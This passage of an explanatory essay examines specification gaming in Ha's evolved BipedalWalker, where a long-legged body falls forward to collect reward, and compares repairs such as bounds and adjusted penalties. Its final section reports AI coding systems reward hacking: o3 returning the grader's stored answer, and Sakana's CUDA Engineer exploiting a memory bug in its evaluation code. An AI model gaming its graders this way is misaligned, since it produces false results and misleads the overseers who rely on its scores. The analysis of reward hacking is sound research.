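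The bounds removed this reversal, but they probably didn't make the reward unhackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the available policies include every small variation on some policy, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one gives every policy the same score. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum doesn't remove the problem. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions, so it doesn't apply directly to BipedalWalker, but a reversal within Ha's bounds is easy to imagine. For example, a lurching walker that used slightly less motor effort would outscore a graceful one.

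Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also notes its strictness and calls it the canonical definition. A hackable reward makes hacking possible, but whether it happens depends on what the search finds. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers who optimize a reward have to limit either the optimization itself or the set of possible policies, which Ha's bounds restrict.

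### Whether the fall counts as gaming

The fall was arguably a correct answer. The agent earns reward for moving its hull to the far end of the course, and the giant's hull got there, or nearly. Krakovna and colleagues accept this view when researchers only want to know how well an algorithm maximizes a given reward. In that case, it doesn't matter whether the algorithm uses a loophole, and finding one is even a good sign.

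Ha wanted to keep the intention of the original design, and the project page for *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design* lists the unbounded runs among things that "didn't work". The environment also treats a fall as a failure by penalizing it.

Ha hadn't planned for his bounded walker to hop, but he presented that as a success, so he didn't object to surprises as such. In *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design*, he calls it "debatable" whether a game might be more entertaining if its designer could go beyond the given specifications. A designer who wanted a toppling giant could count the falling walker as a success. Whether a behavior is specification gaming therefore depends on what the designer wanted, and the label fits the fall given Ha's purpose.

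It is less clear which part of the specification was wrong. Ha left the reward unchanged, but he changed the specification, in the broad sense Krakovna and colleagues give the term, when he removed the bounds. They also point out that specifications often rest on assumptions the designer never thought of. BipedalWalker's reward works only if the robot is much shorter than the course, which was a safe assumption until the robot could redesign its legs.

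Ha's giant did well on the same reward that had trained it, so its fall is not a case of goal misgeneralization. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes goal misgeneralization as an agent competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation, even if its training reward was correct.

### Comparing the repairs

Bounds are useful in practice because they can block tricks the designer hasn't foreseen. Ha could prevent the fall without predicting it, because a limit on leg length rules out every trick that needs very long legs.

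Bounds also exclude unusual designs that work well. Several of Ha's leg parts ended up at or near a limit, which suggests that the limits reduced performance somewhat. *Learning Purposeful Co-designs of Bio-inspired Quadrupedal Robots* (Boekel, Ding and Della Santina, 2026) provides similar evidence from real hardware, a four-legged robot with adjustable leg geometry and knee springiness. Choosing both together gave better results than a fixed design or a more restricted choice, and cut the energy needed for movement by 18.6% on an inspection task and 35.7% when carrying a load. This supports giving the search more features to adjust, but not removing all limits, since the robot's parts had limits of their own.

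#### A reward for smaller legs

Ha's experiment with smaller legs changed the reward instead, with the bounds still in place. He multiplied the reward by

$$1 + \log\left(\frac{\text{original leg area}}{\text{new leg area}}\right)$$

The factor is 1 for legs of the original area and rises as they shrink. With a natural logarithm, it is about 3.5 for the normal-course walker, which had 8% of the original leg area. That walker's ordinary score of 323 became roughly 1,136 points in training. The best walker from the main experiment, which scored 359 with about a third of the original leg area, would have earned about 765. The factor more than made up for the 36-point difference in ordinary score.

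On the Hardcore course, the search made the legs about as thin as it could but kept them long enough for the obstacles, with segments between 26.7 and 47.1 long, compared with 34 in the original. These legs had 27% of the original area, and the walker averaged a score of 312. The average over ten runs was also 312, compared with 326 for learned bodies without the extra reward and 300 for the original body.

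This was a good way to save material, but it could not have replaced the bounds. Area is length times width, so a leg 37 times as long and one thirty-seventh as wide has the same area. The factor stays at 1, and the giant still gets its estimated 356 points. If the legs are even thinner, the factor rises, and so does the reward for falling. The simulation treats leg parts as rigid, so a very thin leg wouldn't buckle, although the physics engine might not handle one reliably.

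Large legs cause a different problem. Above about 2.7 times the original area, the logarithm drops below −1 and the factor turns negative, so penalties add to the score and forward movement reduces it. On legs twice as long and twice as wide, a fall that would ordinarily score −88 scores about +34, which is better than standing still. This can happen even within Ha's bounds, since setting every dimension to 175% makes the leg area just over three times the original, and a fall then scores about +11.

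Early in training, nearly every candidate falls and scores below zero, so multiplying the score by a bonus for smaller legs makes it worse. A factor of 2, for example, doubles the loss. Smaller legs raise the score only once the walker can earn a positive total, which Ha's runs evidently managed.

Newer work uses similar reward terms, with similar side effects. *RoboMoRe* (Fang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) divides performance by the robot's volume to discourage "brute-force scaling". Its design for the Half-Cheetah, a standard two-legged running robot, scores about 41 times as high on this ratio as the human design. But it travels only 135.71 units, compared with 253.69 for the human design, which implies that its volume is about 77 times smaller. Whether this is a good result depends on whether the aim is to save material or to cover distance.

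Subtracting a penalty from the reward avoids the change of sign. *Efficient Morphology-Control Co-Design via Stackelberg Proximal Policy Optimization* tests subtracting a penalty for the robot's mass and number of parts. The heaviest penalty reduced material cost from 1.71 to 0.94, and performance fell from about 11,000 to 6,800. The paper also tests a penalty for motor power, but that would not prevent Ha's giant, because falling uses hardly any power.

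#### A penalty that grows with leg length

A more direct fix would be a larger fall penalty for longer legs, such as 100 points plus 4.3 points per unit of leg length. The extra penalty would cancel the points gained when the hull lands one leg length further on, so a simple fall would score about −108 at any length, and longer legs would no longer help candidates that fall. A robot that can walk on long legs could still use them, and at Ha's upper bound on leg length the extra penalty would be only 17 points.

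The environment applies the penalty for falling only when the hull touches the ground, so a giant walker that crosses the finish line before its hull lands would avoid it. The simulation could keep running after the finish to check whether the robot stays up, but on legs twice the length of the course, the hull would take nearly five more seconds to come down. A walker could also tumble further than one leg length, as Ha's early unbounded walkers may have done, and keep the reward for the extra distance.

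Taking away all the forward reward a robot has earned when it falls would close both gaps, as long as the check for falls continued past the finish. It would also make walking harder to learn, because a robot that falls after forty good steps would score no better than one that falls immediately.

A limit on height is simpler. In two of its tasks, *Efficient Morphology-Control Co-Design* ends the attempt if the body rises above 2.0 units or drops below 0.7, so an extremely tall robot would fail at the start. It removes the height limits for its staircase tasks, where they would have stopped robots from climbing. Sims's repair, in which creatures fell before the test began, also depended on the details of his task. Unlike a bound on size, each of these repairs requires the designer to know about the trick beforehand.

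### Limits and audits in current robot design

Researchers who build their robots have practical reasons to limit the design space. Xu and Hawkes (2026), in *Co-design of trajectory and morphology for a vertical jump-climbing robot*, let the lengths of four links vary between 40 and 120 mm. The motors needed at least 40 mm, and they set the upper limit to avoid "an excessively long robot". The range is 50% either side of the starting length, which is narrower than Ha's. Xu and Hawkes also fixed the order in which the grippers touch and leave the wall, and adjusted the optimization by hand until they saw the motion they wanted. The robot they built climbs at 0.375 meters per second.

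A percentage of an existing design is only a rough guide to what someone could build. *Draft* (Nguyen, Coelho and Kim, 2026) bases its limits on a survey of 114 actuators (motor units) and 49 published robot models. Its design tool rejects actuators outside the survey's range and warns about unusually dense links. It also ties a link's mass to its length, so doubling the length of a four-legged robot's thigh multiplies the thigh's structural mass by about 6.5. Under such a rule, a designer could not avoid the added mass of a longer leg by making it thinner.

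Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Task Reward*, observes that the field judges a body and its controller almost entirely by the reward they earn together. He audits finished robots by replacing the trained controller with a simple rhythmic signal that uses no sensors, then measuring how well the body still performs. Two soft robots whose rewards differed by only 0.2% scored 5.93 and 2.12 on this test. A different simple signal reversed their order, so the result depends heavily on the chosen signal.

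Zhang's audit shows how much a body relies on its controller, which matters to anyone who has to build the body. But the audit would not have exposed Ha's giant, because falling takes almost no control and the giant would probably keep most of its score.

*LACE-CRAFT* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets language models propose both a robot's body and its training reward, but chooses the winner with a separate measure that the models can't change. This stops a candidate from winning merely because its own reward is generous. The measure adds up the robot's distance from its starting point, though, so a long fall could still score well unless it ended the attempt. The models also see video of the selected robot between rounds, which is more likely than the measure to reveal a fall.

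### When the search can reach the grader

Ha's search could change leg dimensions and network weights, but not the code that computed the score. AI models that write programs can sometimes change that code. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scoring code compared the program's result with a correct answer it had already calculated, and o3's program found that answer and returned it. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports explicit reward hacking by two commercial coding agents, Codex and Claude Code.

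Ha encountered the problem again at Sakana AI, a company he co-founded. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, February 20, 2025), which he co-authored, describes a system that uses language models and evolutionary search to write faster CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors. Sakana claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times, but outside testers could not confirm them.

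*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* reports that by February 24 the company had admitted that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let it avoid the check for correct answers in a number of cases. The newsletter Import AI (2025) wrote that the system had "essentially marked its own homework". Sakana apologized, made the evaluation code more robust and began revising the paper, according to its statement on Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* page.

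In both cases a search raised its score in a way the designers didn't want, but the walker's score was accurate. Its hull did travel the distance it earned points for, and the mistake was to treat that distance as evidence of walking. Sakana's evaluation sometimes marked answers correct without checking them, so its score was wrong.

Ha could prevent the fall by limiting a few lengths, but a program has no similar range of safe values, so Sakana had to protect the evaluation code. Ha also recognized his giant as a failure and published it as a blooper, whereas Sakana published its speedups as results and learned of the exploit from readers who tested the kernels.
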